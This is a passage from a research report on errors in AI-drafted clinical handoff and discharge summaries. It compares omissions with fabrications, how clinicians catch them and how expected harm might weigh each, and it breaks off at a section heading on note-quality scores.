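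How often an AI omits or invents facts also depends heavily on how much freedom it has to choose what to include. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* describes a scribe that used video as well as sound to record medication histories. It got 46 of 2,160 data points wrong, with 36 commission errors and only 10 omissions. The video probably helped, but the task also consisted largely of set details, such as drug names and strengths, so the scribe had little to select. This task is more like writing the medication list in a handoff than summarizing a hospital stay.

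Some scribe errors should be rarer in handoffs. A chart normally contains the patient's name and sex, and a system that reads text cannot mishear a drug name, although the chart may already contain one that someone else misheard.

One kind of commission error, recording something planned as already done, does seem likely to carry over. Fox and colleagues confirmed 32 findings in which a scribe documented a planned investigation as complete, including a heart tracing that the patient still had to arrange with reception. The transfer-call summaries listed drugs as given when a doctor had only considered them. In two of the emergency summaries, GPT-4 presented an interim plan as the final one. The error appeared with quite different kinds of source, so a long chart is unlikely to prevent it. In a handoff, it could remove a task from the night doctor's list, like the invented potassium result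 in the hypothetical case.

Omissions may also vary from one draft to the next. Kernberg and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write three notes from each transcript. On average, 53% of the facts were correct in all three notes, and nearly 30% were correct in only one or two. If current systems still vary like this, a fact could appear in the evening handoff summary but not the morning one, even though nothing about it in the chart has changed.

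### Why the rates cannot be ranked

The published rates can't show which system omits the most, because they have different denominators. Suppose the hypothetical 70-year-old's chart has 580 sentences, and his doctors agree that 20 facts belong in the summary. The AI writes 15 sentences. It omits the repeat potassium test and his poor kidney function, each of which takes up one sentence of the chart, and it invents a sulfonamide allergy.

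| What the rate is a share of | Omissions | Fabrications | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 1 (100%) | Williams and colleagues |
| All errors | 2 of 3 (67%) | 1 of 3 (33%) | Biro and colleagues |
| Facts that belong in the summary | 2 of 20 (10%) | Not counted | Anderson and colleagues (for all errors together) |
| Sentences | 2 of 580 in the chart (0.3%) | 1 of 15 in the summary (7%) | Asgari and colleagues |

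The draft has twice as many omissions as fabrications, but its fabrication rate is about 20 times its omission rate because fabrications are counted per summary sentence and omissions per chart sentence, and the chart is much longer. Asgari and colleagues (2025), whose figures Fox and colleagues quote, counted hallucinations in 1.47% of note sentences and omissions in 3.45% of transcript sentences, so those two percentages can't be compared directly either.

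The share of errors that are omissions can mislead in another way. If the AI stopped inventing the allergy, that share would rise from 67% to 100%, even though the summary would be better and still lack the same facts. A high share may therefore mean only that a system makes few false statements. The share of summaries with an omission has a different weakness, because it counts a summary that lacks one fact the same as one that lacks ten.

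Two of the scribe studies at least report the same measure, the share of notes with omissions. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% they quote from a pilot at UC Davis, where Taylor and colleagues had physicians assess 356 of their own AI-drafted notes. But the methods were so different that the similarity could be a coincidence.

How researchers collect errors matters as much as the denominator. If the night doctor reads the flawed draft and comments only that the potassium test is missing, a study based on comments will record one omission and no fabrication. If she is too busy to comment, it will record no errors. A reviewer who compares the draft with the chart line by line should find all three.

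Reviewers need a rule for what belongs in the summary. If the draft mentions under medications that a dose was lowered because of the patient's kidneys, the models Fox and colleagues used would probably count his kidney function as present. A reviewer who expects it in the patient summary section would count it as missing. Williams and colleagues left such decisions to the residents, while Anderson and colleagues used a list prepared in advance.

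A written rubric can make judgments of a detail's importance more consistent. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), two AI models graded how important various details from consultations were. Without a rubric, they barely agreed (a kappa of 0.18). With one, agreement between two graders reached 0.66, although the models and the set of details had also changed.

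## How harmful is each kind of error, and do clinicians catch it?

In the largest study to grade both kinds of error, clinicians judged 44% of the false statements in AI-drafted notes to be serious, compared with 17% of the omissions. Omissions still made up about three quarters of the serious errors because there were so many more of them. Not all smaller studies found the same pattern. Clinicians who review AI drafts miss many errors of both kinds, and nobody seems to have measured how many the receiver of a handoff would catch. Almost all the evidence on harm comes from people rating what an error could do if nobody corrected it.

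### Safety ratings for emergency handoff notes

The most direct evidence on handoffs comes from Hartman and colleagues, who had physicians rate the danger of each kind of error separately. They trained their system on the records of 1,500 patients admitted through a New York emergency department and held back another 100. Three emergency physicians reviewed the records of 50 of those 100 patients and rated two handoff notes for each, one written by the AI and one by a physician.

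The safety scale ran from 1 (life-threatening) to 5 (no risk identified). The physicians rated the worst case, in which the AI's note goes to the ward and nobody corrects it. With three raters and 50 patients, there were 150 ratings for each kind of error. The most serious rating anyone gave was 2.

| Failing | AI notes: mean safety | AI notes: ratings of 2 | Physicians' notes: mean safety | Physicians' notes: ratings of 2 |
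|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incompleteness | 4.20 | 13 (8.7%) | 4.50 | 0 |
| Faulty logic | 4.60 | 11 (7.3%) | 4.94 | 0 |
| Knowledge gap | 4.88 | 3 (2.0%) | 4.90 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Hallucination | 4.96 | 0 | 5.00 | 0 |

Incompleteness looks like the main danger here, but these ratings can't show how dangerous a hallucination is when one occurs. Only five of the 150 ratings attributed any risk to hallucination, which is too few to judge, and all five were 4s. The mean of 4.96 for hallucination mostly reflects how rare hallucinations were, because a note without one scores 5.

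Faulty logic complicates the comparison because it was a less common problem than incompleteness but more likely to be a serious one. A wrong conclusion drawn from facts in the record is a commission error under the definitions used here, although it is not a fabrication. The physicians saw some risk from faulty logic in 36 ratings, 11 of which (31%) were 2s, and some risk from incompleteness in 90 ratings, 13 of which (14%) were 2s.

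These are counts of ratings, not notes. If all three physicians gave a 2 because of the same missing fact, that fact counts three times, so the 13 ratings could come from as few as five notes. The raters also weren't independent, since they were among the paper's authors and had helped prepare the training data.

Only the AI notes had gaps that a rater considered dangerous enough for a 2, but the average quality scores would not have revealed this. The average quality scores for completeness were close, at 4.00 for the AI notes and 4.16 for the physicians' notes.

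Hartman and colleagues used a small version of Llama 2, which is now outdated, because patient data could not leave the hospital and its hardware was limited. More recent systems have compared better with physicians on completeness. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* describes a study in which senior physicians rated AI-drafted hospital courses as more complete than physician-written ones. In a South Korean study of emergency discharge notes, reported by the urgent care journal JUCM, unedited AI drafts scored 4.34 out of 5 for completeness, while physicians' own notes scored 4.03.

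These are overall impressions, and a note can seem complete while missing a critical fact. Lin and colleagues' reviewers confirmed several omissions per summary even when the model was much newer than Llama 2.

### How many errors of each kind are serious

The largest set of severity grades comes from Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. Most of the team worked at Tortus AI, a London company that was developing its own system for drafting notes. They had a model write 450 notes from transcripts of 25 mock primary care consultations, using 18 combinations of prompt and workflow. In their 2024 preprint, they identify the model as the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which Williams and colleagues also tested on emergency visits.

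Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note. They graded an error as major when it could change the patient's diagnosis or management if left uncorrected. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

The doctors found hallucinations in 191 of 12,999 note sentences and omissions in 1,712 of 49,590 transcript sentences. Those denominators differ, so errors per note are a better comparison. Each note averaged 0.4 hallucinations and 3.8 omissions, which makes omissions about nine times as common. Of the hallucinations, 30% were negations, in which the note denied a clinically relevant fact, rather than fabrications.

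The doctors graded 84 of the hallucinations and 286 of the omissions as major. The table shows these counts as shares of each kind of error and compares them with the shares from the study of interns' medication lists described above and from Hartman and colleagues.

| Study | What counts as serious | Omissions | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication lists, 2006 | Could cause severe harm | 65 of 580 (11%) | 72 of 188 (38%) |
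| Asgari and colleagues | Could change diagnosis or management | 286 of 1,712 (17%) | 84 of 191 (44%) |
| Hartman and colleagues | A safety rating of 2, among ratings that saw any risk | 13 of 90 (14%) | Faulty logic: 11 of 36 (31%). Hallucination: 0 of 5 |

In the AI notes that Asgari and colleagues studied, as in the medication lists, omissions were more frequent, but a smaller share of them were serious. The notes still had more than three major omissions for every major hallucination, while the medication lists had similar numbers of serious errors of each kind.

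Not all other studies of AI drafts find that false statements are more serious than omissions. In the emergency summaries studied by Williams and colleagues, the average fabrication scored lower for potential harm than the average omission, but fabricated routine follow-up advice pulled down the average for fabrications. In the mock consultations, many minor omissions similarly lowered the average severity of omissions, because the doctors marked every clinically relevant sentence missing from the note. The average severity of an error depends heavily on how many trivial errors the reviewers count.

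The number of serious errors per note should depend less on that decision. The mock consultations averaged 0.64 major omissions and 0.19 major hallucinations per note. The most dangerous errors in Anderson and colleagues' scribe audit also mostly involved omissions, so omissions probably account for most of the serious errors in clinic notes. The evidence for handoff notes is much thinner, and in Hartman and colleagues' ratings faulty logic was almost as much of a concern as incompleteness.

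Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, whereas 55% of major omissions concerned the patient's current problem and 35% their history, including medications and allergies. Only 10% of major omissions concerned the plan or what the doctor had explained to the patient. That figure may not apply to handoffs, because the doctor usually states the plan aloud in a consultation, while a handoff system may have to piece it together from orders and notes by several people.

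The totals combine results from good and bad versions of the system. One version, which first had the model break the transcript into short facts, produced 25 of the 84 major hallucinations, and the team rejected it. Between two other versions, major omissions across the 25 consultations fell from 24 to 10, and major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1. Among other changes, the better version's prompt added an instruction to always record whether the patient had drug allergies.

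Better models have long since replaced GPT-4, but commercial products still make serious errors. In the August 2026 audit of three scribes, Fox and colleagues found that the largest group of errors was missing or wrong allergy and medication information.

### Potential harm and actual harm

Few studies even rate the potential harm of errors. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summarization, cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analyzed how the model's errors could harm patients.

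In the studies that rate harm, raters generally judge what would happen if nobody corrected the error. Physicians in the UC Davis scribe pilot, described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, rated their notes this way too. This is a reasonable way to compare errors, but it doesn't account for how often other safeguards protect the patient. If the hypothetical 70-year-old's summary lacks the repeat potassium test, a rater would probably grade the omission as life-threatening. But a nurse might still draw the blood at 22:00 because the order is in the system, and the laboratory might phone if the result is dangerous.

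Asgari and colleagues combined severity and likelihood into a risk score, using a table adapted from safety assessments of medical devices. An error that could possibly kill one patient scores 3 out of 5, the same as one that is almost certain to cause a single patient a minor inconvenience. They based likelihood on how often the error appeared in a batch of notes, but the chance that a clinician acts on the error, or that it harms a patient, remains an assumption.

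A trial from October 2026 comes closer to normal practice because it examined records after clinicians had corrected them. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, reports that researchers randomized 153 children leaving an emergency department to receive either template-based or AI-drafted documents, and analyzed 117 of the children. None of the final records for physicians contained a discrepancy that the researchers rated as seriously consequential. But only 58 of those records began as AI drafts, so the result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%. The trial did not follow the children's long-term health.

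### What clinicians catch when they review a draft

Joshua Biro, who led one of the scribe audits described above, also worked on a 2025 test of whether physicians notice errors in AI drafts. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained errors, and at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each flawed draft. On average, physicians missed two thirds of them, and only one physician addressed all four. Still, 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use.

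Fox and colleagues report that the physicians in the same experiment caught roughly a quarter to a third of omissions, and about the same share of objective errors. This is weak evidence against the common view that people find omissions much harder to spot. Four flawed drafts can include only a few different omissions, and one unusually obvious gap could change the result. Gaps are also easier to find in a reply to a patient than in a summary of a hospital stay, since the patient's question suggests what the answer should contain.

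Other figures that Fox and colleagues collected suggest that access to the source helps:

- Clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions in a 2026 study by Bedi and colleagues. Fox and colleagues treat this as an optimistic upper bound.
- Twelve radiologists looked for missing words in radiology reports and caught between 42% and 92% of them, with an average of 61.8%. This is an easier task, because the surrounding text can show that a word is missing.
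- Two physicians judged whether clinical texts contained a false statement and were right 81% and 69% of the time. These figures include correct verdicts on texts without errors, so they are not catch rates.

In the October 2026 trial, clinicians caught some kinds of false statements much more often than others. They edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts, removing 18 of 22 additions unsupported by the record but correcting only 6 of 22 abbreviations that the AI had expanded wrongly. "MS", for example, can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), and either would look normal in a medical history. Yesil suggests that clinicians readily notice an unsupported claim but skim past a plausible expansion.

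By this report's definitions, the clinicians caught most of the fabrications but missed most of the altered facts. A hospital that reported only how many fabrications its staff removed would therefore overestimate how well they check summaries. Yesil gives no figure for omissions, so we can't tell from the trial whether they are harder or easier for clinicians to catch.

Editing can also make a draft less complete. In the South Korean study, six emergency physicians edited AI drafts for 50 cases that they had already written up by hand, so they should have been able to spot omissions. JUCM reports that the completeness score nevertheless fell from 4.34 before editing to 4.23 after it. The drop is small, and the physicians may have cut details on purpose to shorten the notes. The edited notes still scored higher than the physicians' handwritten ones on completeness and correctness.

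Human checking can work very well for other kinds of error. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people checked notes produced by speech recognition. A misheard word is probably easier to notice than a fluent false statement, because it often makes no sense in its sentence. The paper adds that omissions may be particularly hard to identify, but the planted-error experiment does not clearly support this.

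### Trust in polished drafts

People who work with a mostly reliable automated system tend to accept its output even when other information contradicts it. Researchers call this automation bias. William Small, who led the NYU Langone study, attributes what happened there to this bias.

That study tested a tool built into Epic's records software on 100 general medicine admissions. Residents edited a smaller share of the AI-written hospital courses than of the physician-written ones, and the attending physicians (the senior doctors responsible for the patients) then flagged more inaccuracies in the ones that began as AI drafts. Becker's Hospital Review gives no counts of the edits or the inaccuracies. A good draft needs few changes, but light editing together with more inaccuracies suggests that the residents trusted the AI drafts too much. Alternatively, the AI may have made more mistakes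 to begin with, and the residents caught a normal share of them.

The clearest experiment on automation bias involved images. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

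A suggested category for a mammogram is quite different from a page of prose. Fluent, confident writing plausibly makes automation bias worse, according to the review, which found no study that tested this directly. Maxim Topaz, a nursing and data science researcher at Columbia University, warns in The Hospitalist that AI tends to fill gaps with plausible language, which can hide omissions. For example, the draft that gives the hypothetical patient's repeat potassium as "normal" would hide the fact that the test is still pending, because a reader who looks for a potassium result will find one.

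Data from everyday use are consistent with this concern but don't prove it. A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) reports that physicians change a median of 9% of the words in an AI-drafted note and sign nearly one note in seven without changing anything, though some of those notes may have needed no changes. *Ambient AI in primary care* describes a survey of British family doctors in which 44% of the 141 who used AI scribes said they found errors in 10 to 30% of the documentation. About half of the users considered the errors insignificant or minor, but they could judge only the errors they had noticed.

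### Why the receiver is worse placed than the author

Most of these studies tested clinicians reviewing a draft before it went out. In a handoff, the outgoing doctor may review the summary, but the receiver then has to act on it with whatever errors remain.

Suppose the day doctor reads the draft that omits the repeat potassium test. She ordered the test that afternoon, so she may remember it and notice the omission. The night doctor has never met the patient and doesn't know about the test. To find it, she would have to go through the chart of a patient whose summary gives her no reason to worry.

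A clinician may not have time to check every summary. *For the record* cites a simulation in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit one AI-drafted note. At that speed, checking the summaries of 20 patients would take an hour and a half. The recorded sign-outs at Yale-New Haven took a median of 35 seconds each.

This comparison of author and receiver is an inference from how handoffs work. The physicians in the planted-error experiment were perhaps closest to a receiver's position because they had no source document to check against. They caught at most a third of the errors. But they were reviewing replies to patients in a simulation and would not be caring for those patients overnight.

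The author's knowledge can also be a disadvantage. An author who knows that a repeat test is due may read that fact into a draft that omits it, much as the interns in Chang and colleagues' study overestimated what they had passed on. A receiver without that knowledge may notice that the draft lists no follow-up for a high potassium, and may also examine the patient or talk to the nurse. At NYU Langone, attending physicians found inaccuracies that remained after the residents' editing, so a second reader can catch some of what the first misses, at least when a study asks for a careful review.

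After that study, NYU Langone linked every fact in its AI summaries to the clinical note it came from, so clinicians can check it quickly. With such links, the night doctor could see that nothing in the chart supports the invented sulfonamide allergy. The links would not help her find the missing potassium test, because an omitted fact has no link.

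## How should an omission be weighed against a fabrication?

An omission should be weighed against a fabrication by estimating how much harm each is likely to cause. No fixed ratio between the two can be right, because the harm depends on which fact is missing or false and on what the receiver would have done with it. A false normal potassium result is worse than a missing potassium test, but a missing penicillin allergy is usually worse than an invented allergy.

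### Expected harm

The expected harm from errors in a set of summaries is a sum over the kinds of error:

expected harm = sum of (rate × mean harm × chance that nobody catches the error in time)

For each kind of error, the rate is the number of errors of that kind per summary, and the mean harm is the average harm one of them causes if no one corrects it. "Omission" and "fabrication" can each be treated as one kind, but narrower kinds such as "missing allergy" give better estimates because the errors within them are more alike.

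In the interns' medication lists, omissions were 3.1 times as common as commission errors, but a commission error was 3.4 times as likely to be potentially severe. These ratios nearly cancel, leaving 65 potentially severe omissions and 72 potentially severe commission errors. If only these errors count, and all are equally likely to go unnoticed, commission errors account for 53% of the expected harm.

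Persistence is the closest measure in the data of the chance that nobody catches an error. Of the 65 severe omissions, 31 lasted beyond the first day. About 53% of commission errors lasted that long, and the team found no link between their persistence and severity, so roughly 38 of the 72 severe ones should have lasted too. This still slightly favors treating commission errors as the larger problem. Applying the average persistence of all omissions (68%) to the severe ones would have reversed the order, with 44 lasting omissions against 38 lasting commission errors.

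We can't tell from these data which kind did more harm. Persistence shows only whether an intern corrected the list, and a night doctor may have noticed the error long before that or acted on it within hours. The result also counts only errors that could have caused severe harm. Roughly another 270 could have caused moderate harm. If these were divided between the two kinds in the same proportion as the remaining errors, about 220 would be omissions and 50 would be commission errors. Counting each as a tenth of a severe error, omissions would then outweigh commission errors by 87 to 77.

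AI-drafted notes may have a different balance. In notes from mock consultations, Asgari and colleagues found over three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations. A major hallucination would have to be over three times as harmful as a major omission, or over three times as likely to go uncaught, for the two types of error to cause equal expected harm in total.

### The four flawed summaries compared

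The table applies the same calculation to a single patient, the 70-year-old with high potassium and a penicillin allergy, and scores harm on a scale where death is 100 points. The numbers are invented for illustration. Each draft contains one error, so the rate is 1, and the mean harm is the chance that the error matters tonight multiplied by the harm if it does.

| Draft | Chance it matters tonight | Harm if it does | Chance nobody catches it | Expected harm |
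|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat potassium test missing | 30% | 60 | 25% | 4.5 |
| Repeat potassium falsely normal | 30% | 60 | 50% | 9.0 |
| Penicillin allergy missing | 5% | 80 | 20% | 0.8 |
| Sulfonamide allergy invented | 2% | 5 | 90% | 0.09 |

Both potassium errors matter only if the potassium rises again, and the danger is then the same. Someone is more likely to step in if the draft only leaves out the test, because the order for it still stands. If the draft gives a fabricated normal result, the night doctor may cancel the order as a duplicate.

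With the allergies, the omission is worse. Omitting a penicillin allergy could lead to anaphylaxis, though the pharmacist or the patient may well prevent it. An invented sulfonamide allergy will probably go unnoticed, but usually the patient just gets a different antibiotic.

In this example, the fabrication is twice as harmful as the omission for potassium but about a ninth as harmful for allergies. Counting every fabrication as two omissions would give the correct ratio for potassium but overstate the relative harm of the allergy fabrication by a factor of about 18.

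Which error ranks as worse also depends on local safeguards. Suppose the hospital's prescribing software blocks penicillin so reliably that the chance that nobody catches the missing allergy falls from 20% to 2%. The omission's expected harm would then be 0.08, about the same as that of the invented allergy.

### When to include a fact

A summary should include a fact when the chance that it matters, times the harm of leaving it out, outweighs the attention needed to read it. The estimate of harm should account for the chance that the reader learns the fact some other way.

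Suppose reading one more line does the equivalent of 0.02 points of harm. The repeat test is worth 4.5 points and the penicillin allergy 0.8, so both belong in the summary, even though the allergy has a 95% chance of being irrelevant tonight. A kidney stone from 20 years ago might matter on one night in a thousand and do 5 points of harm if unknown. That comes to 0.005 points, so the summary should leave it out.

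Each added line takes time to read and makes the other lines easier to miss. If padding raises the chance that the night doctor overlooks the repeat test from 2% to 10%, it adds 0.36 points of expected harm, four times as much as the invented allergy. The sign-out that listed a gastrointestinal bleed as problem number ten made the bleed easy to miss in this way.

In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence on how much reading it takes to guard against omissions. Their system scores every sentence of the source record for importance and for whether the summary covers it, then shows a reviewer the sentences that seem important and missing. They set it to miss, on average, no more than 15% of a summary's true omissions. This meant showing about two sentences for short radiology reports, but 62 to 72% of the source for hospital stays and other long documents.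 In one set of discharge records, that was 236 sentences per patient, which would take about 20 minutes to read at five seconds each.

This is the burden on someone checking a draft, so we can't use it to decide how long a summary should be. But near-complete protection against omissions can require rereading most of the chart. A hospital can shorten the list by accepting a higher risk of omissions. Bedi and colleagues suggest a strict limit where missed content is harmful, as with discharge medication plans, and a looser one where a later reader will still check the source.

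Lin and colleagues control the burden more directly by fixing the number of sentences their system considers. Even the 100 highest-ranked sentences from an admission included only about 52% of those reflected in a clinician's summary. Many of the omitted sentences were probably background that no reader would miss, but a short list clearly can't include everything a clinician might use.

### When to state an uncertain claim

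A draft may also contain claims that are only probably true, for instance when two notes in the chart conflict. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, b the benefit of stating it if it is true, and h the harm of stating it if it is false, both compared with leaving it out. On average, stating the claim gains p × b and loses (1 − p) × h. The gain exceeds the loss only when p is greater than h/(b + h).

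Doctors have long had the same rule for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) describes Pauker and Kassirer's classic model, under which doctors should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by H gives H/(B + H).

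*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a scoring rule for testing language models. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, which is 9 points at a threshold of 90%. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to follow such thresholds on questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. As the stated target rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still below the 90% target.

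Both schemes give a score of zero for saying nothing, which makes sense for an exam question. But in a handoff, omitting a penicillin allergy can do harm. The benefit b therefore has to include the harm that leaving the claim out would cause, or the rule will favor drafts that omit too much.

With the numbers from the table, the repeat potassium has a 70% chance of being normal. A true statement that it is normal might save the night doctor a few minutes, worth perhaps 0.1 points. A false one has an expected harm of 30 points (60 points times a 50% chance that nobody catches it). The statement would need at least a 99.7% chance of being true (30/30.1) to justify including it, so a draft should not contain even a good guess about the result.

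The threshold for the penicillin allergy is much lower. Suppose the allergy appears in one old note but not on the allergy list. Stating it is worth 0.8 points if it is true. If it is false, the patient may needlessly get a different antibiotic, with an expected harm of about 0.23 points. The threshold is then 22%, so stating the allergy can be better than omitting it even when it is probably false.

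The draft can also mark the allergy as unconfirmed. The night doctor would then probably ask the patient before giving penicillin. If marking the allergy keeps 90% of the benefit of stating it plainly and 20% of the harm, the best choice is to leave it out when the probability that it is real is below about 6%, mark it between 6% and 69%, and state it plainly above that.

Readers may start to ignore flags if there are too many. Bedi and colleagues flag suspect sentences in a draft instead of deleting them. Their method flagged 83 to 95% of the hallucinated sentences and 8 to 24% of all sentences. The hallucination rate in each set of documents implies that roughly half to four fifths of the flagged sentences were sound.

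### The case for penalizing fabrications more heavily

The usual argument for treating fabrications as worse than omissions is that a false statement misdirects action. An omission often leaves the receiver uncertain, as it did the interns interviewed in 2005, and an uncertain doctor may check the chart, but a doctor who reads a fabricated normal result has no reason to. In the medication lists and the mock consultations, a larger share of the false statements than of the omissions were graded as serious, which fits this argument.

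False statements can also spread. If a clinician signs a summary with an invented allergy, it becomes part of the record, and the next AI summary can repeat it faithfully. A fact missing from one summary usually stays in the chart, so the next summary may include it. Based on the numbers in the table, the invented sulfonamide allergy would cause as much expected harm over nine similar nights as the missing penicillin allergy does in one.

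Fabrications damage trust. A doctor who has caught an invented test result may also doubt the correct ones. That doubt is harmful if it leads her to ignore a true warning, but it could also make her check drafts more carefully, which would reduce the harm from both kinds of error. Discovering a serious omission might have the same effect.

### Omission bias

People may also judge fabrications more harshly than omissions because of what psychologists call omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by an action as worse than the same harm caused by a failure to act.

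*Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) reports the original experiments, in which 57 students read stories with several endings. In one story, a tennis player knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the restaurant's salad dressing and hopes to make him ill. He either recommends the dressing or keeps quiet while the opponent orders it. Most students (65%) rated keeping quiet as less immoral than recommending the dressing, and only one rated it as worse. In another story, a witness to a car accident either lies to the police or says nothing, and 68% rated silence as less bad. Many students said that the silent person had not really caused the harm.

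In another experiment, where no one meant any harm, participants imagined a patient with a 20% risk of brain damage from an infection. A treatment could prevent this but carried a 15% risk of its own. In 13% of comparisons, participants rated doing nothing above the safer treatment. When the risks were reversed, they preferred the riskier treatment in only 2%. Most participants chose the lower risk each time, so the bias toward inaction affected a minority of these decisions.

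In vaccination studies, many people similarly refuse a vaccine that is less deadly than the disease. *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall* describes a design by Ritov and Baron in which a disease kills 10 in 10,000 unvaccinated children, and participants decide whether to use a vaccine that itself kills between 0 and 10 in 10,000.

Critics have argued that vaccination is too complicated a moral issue to test the bias, and that the effect might disappear if each person saw only one version of a story. *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) tested the second point by showing 313 people the tennis and accident stories with only one ending per story. Participants still rated harmful actions as more immoral than harmful omissions, by a little under half a standard deviation. *Action and Inaction in Moral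 Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis of 21 samples, found a similar average effect, but with a wide range of uncertainty (0.14 to 0.77) and some signs of publication bias. The effect was stronger for moral judgment and blame than for decisions, with some indication that it depends on a person's responsibilities.

Doctors, who have a duty to act, don't always show omission bias in its simple form. *Intuitive weights of harm for therapeutic decision making in smear-negative pulmonary Tuberculosis* (Sreeramareddy, Rahman and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 242 physicians in India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. The physicians gave about three times as much weight to leaving tuberculosis untreated as to treating someone who didn't have it, but a calculation from published rates of death and illness gave a ratio of 16 to 1. The physicians recognized that the omission was worse but seem to have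 underestimated by how much. They also overestimated the risk of dying from the treatment about eightfold.

None of these experiments asked people to grade errors in summaries, so applying their results to AI drafts is an inference. An AI system that leaves out an allergy has no malice, unlike the tennis player who stays silent, but someone grading the draft may still see an invented result as the system's fault and a missing one as bad luck. Replacing the grader with a language model may not help. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports a study in which language models showed a stronger omission bias than people did when advising on moral dilemmas.

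### The case for giving omissions equal or greater weight

Omissions are more common than fabrications in most studies of AI drafts, and they accounted for most of the serious errors in the mock consultations. They are also harder to look for, since a hospital can't realistically ask its staff to check everything a summary leaves out.

Source links may strengthen this argument. They make fabrications easier to catch but don't expose omissions, so omissions would account for a larger share of the remaining harm. Tools that look for omissions could lower that share. In a preliminary study of 75 reviews by Bedi and colleagues, flags from one such system raised the share of omissions covered from about half to 79.0% without making reviews longer, though the share clinicians identified themselves rose only to 60.3%.

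The system also avoids deciding how many omissions equal one hallucination by setting a separate limit for each kind of error. Both limits were 15% in the main tests, but they did not treat the errors equally. The hallucination limit applies to the chance that a summary contains any unflagged hallucination, while the omission limit applies to the average share of omissions that the system fails to show. Missing one of ten hallucinations in a summary therefore counts as a complete failure, while missing one of ten omissions counts as a tenth of a failure.

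### Attaching weights to facts: MED-OMIT

Another position is that an error's weight should depend on the fact involved, whether that fact is omitted or fabricated. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) applies this to omissions from the patient history in a clinic note, weighting each missing fact by how much it could affect the diagnosis.

A language model (GPT-4 in the tests) lists the facts in the conversation between patient and clinician and identifies those missing from the note. It also lists up to ten possible diagnoses based on the conversation, then rates each fact's importance to those diagnoses as critical (1 point), important (0.5) or other (0.1).

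A separate uniqueness score protects clues to unlikely diagnoses. The model groups the facts that support or count against each diagnosis by the underlying mechanism, such as inflammation. A fact in a group of four scores 1/4, because the other three would still provide similar evidence, and a fact alone in its group scores 1. Each missing fact counts at its highest score, and these scores are added up for the note.

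In one example, a 49-year-old woman has fatigue and dizziness. The AI-written note leaves out her low hemoglobin (1 point), her slightly reduced heart function (0.5), and three details worth 0.1 each, including a trip to Vermont. The omissions total 1.8 points, mostly from the low hemoglobin, which could explain her fatigue. If a doctor suspected Lyme disease, the trip to Vermont could also be critical.

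Three doctors reviewed 330 facts. They agreed with the system 80% of the time on whether a fact was missing and 89.3% of the time on its importance. The importance figure is probably too high because the doctors saw the system's rating and only had to change it if they disagreed.

The weights also made almost no difference when Schumacher and colleagues compared eight language models. The average weight per missing fact was between 0.63 and 0.66 for every model, and ranking the models by weighted score gives the same order as ranking them by number of omissions. The uniqueness score may be partly responsible, since it gives full weight to any fact that stands alone. The weights could still help distinguish individual notes.

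The team found other problems when it examined ten cases. The system counted a fact as missing even if the note left out only a minor part of it, such as which foods a patient was avoiding on a low-salt diet. It sometimes grouped facts under a mechanism that did not exist, or used a broad inference to treat a fact as evidence against a diagnosis.

The scoring also doesn't penalize length, and a note that includes everything gets the best possible score. A note loses 0.1 points for each trivial fact it rightly leaves out, so ten trivial omissions count as much as one critical one.

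The method's most serious limitation for handoffs is that it weights facts only by their effect on diagnosis. The night doctor already knows that the 70-year-old has high potassium. The patient's penicillin allergy and the time of his next blood test wouldn't change that diagnosis, so the method could give both very little weight, even though omitting either could kill him.

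## Do note-quality scores register a missing critical fact?

Most note-quality scores barely change when a summary omits one critical fact. Human rating scales usually include an item for completeness, but evaluators average it with the other items, which mostly removes its effect. Many automated scores measure how closely a draft resembles a clinician's note, and those notes also leave out important facts.

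### PDQI-9 and PDSQI-9

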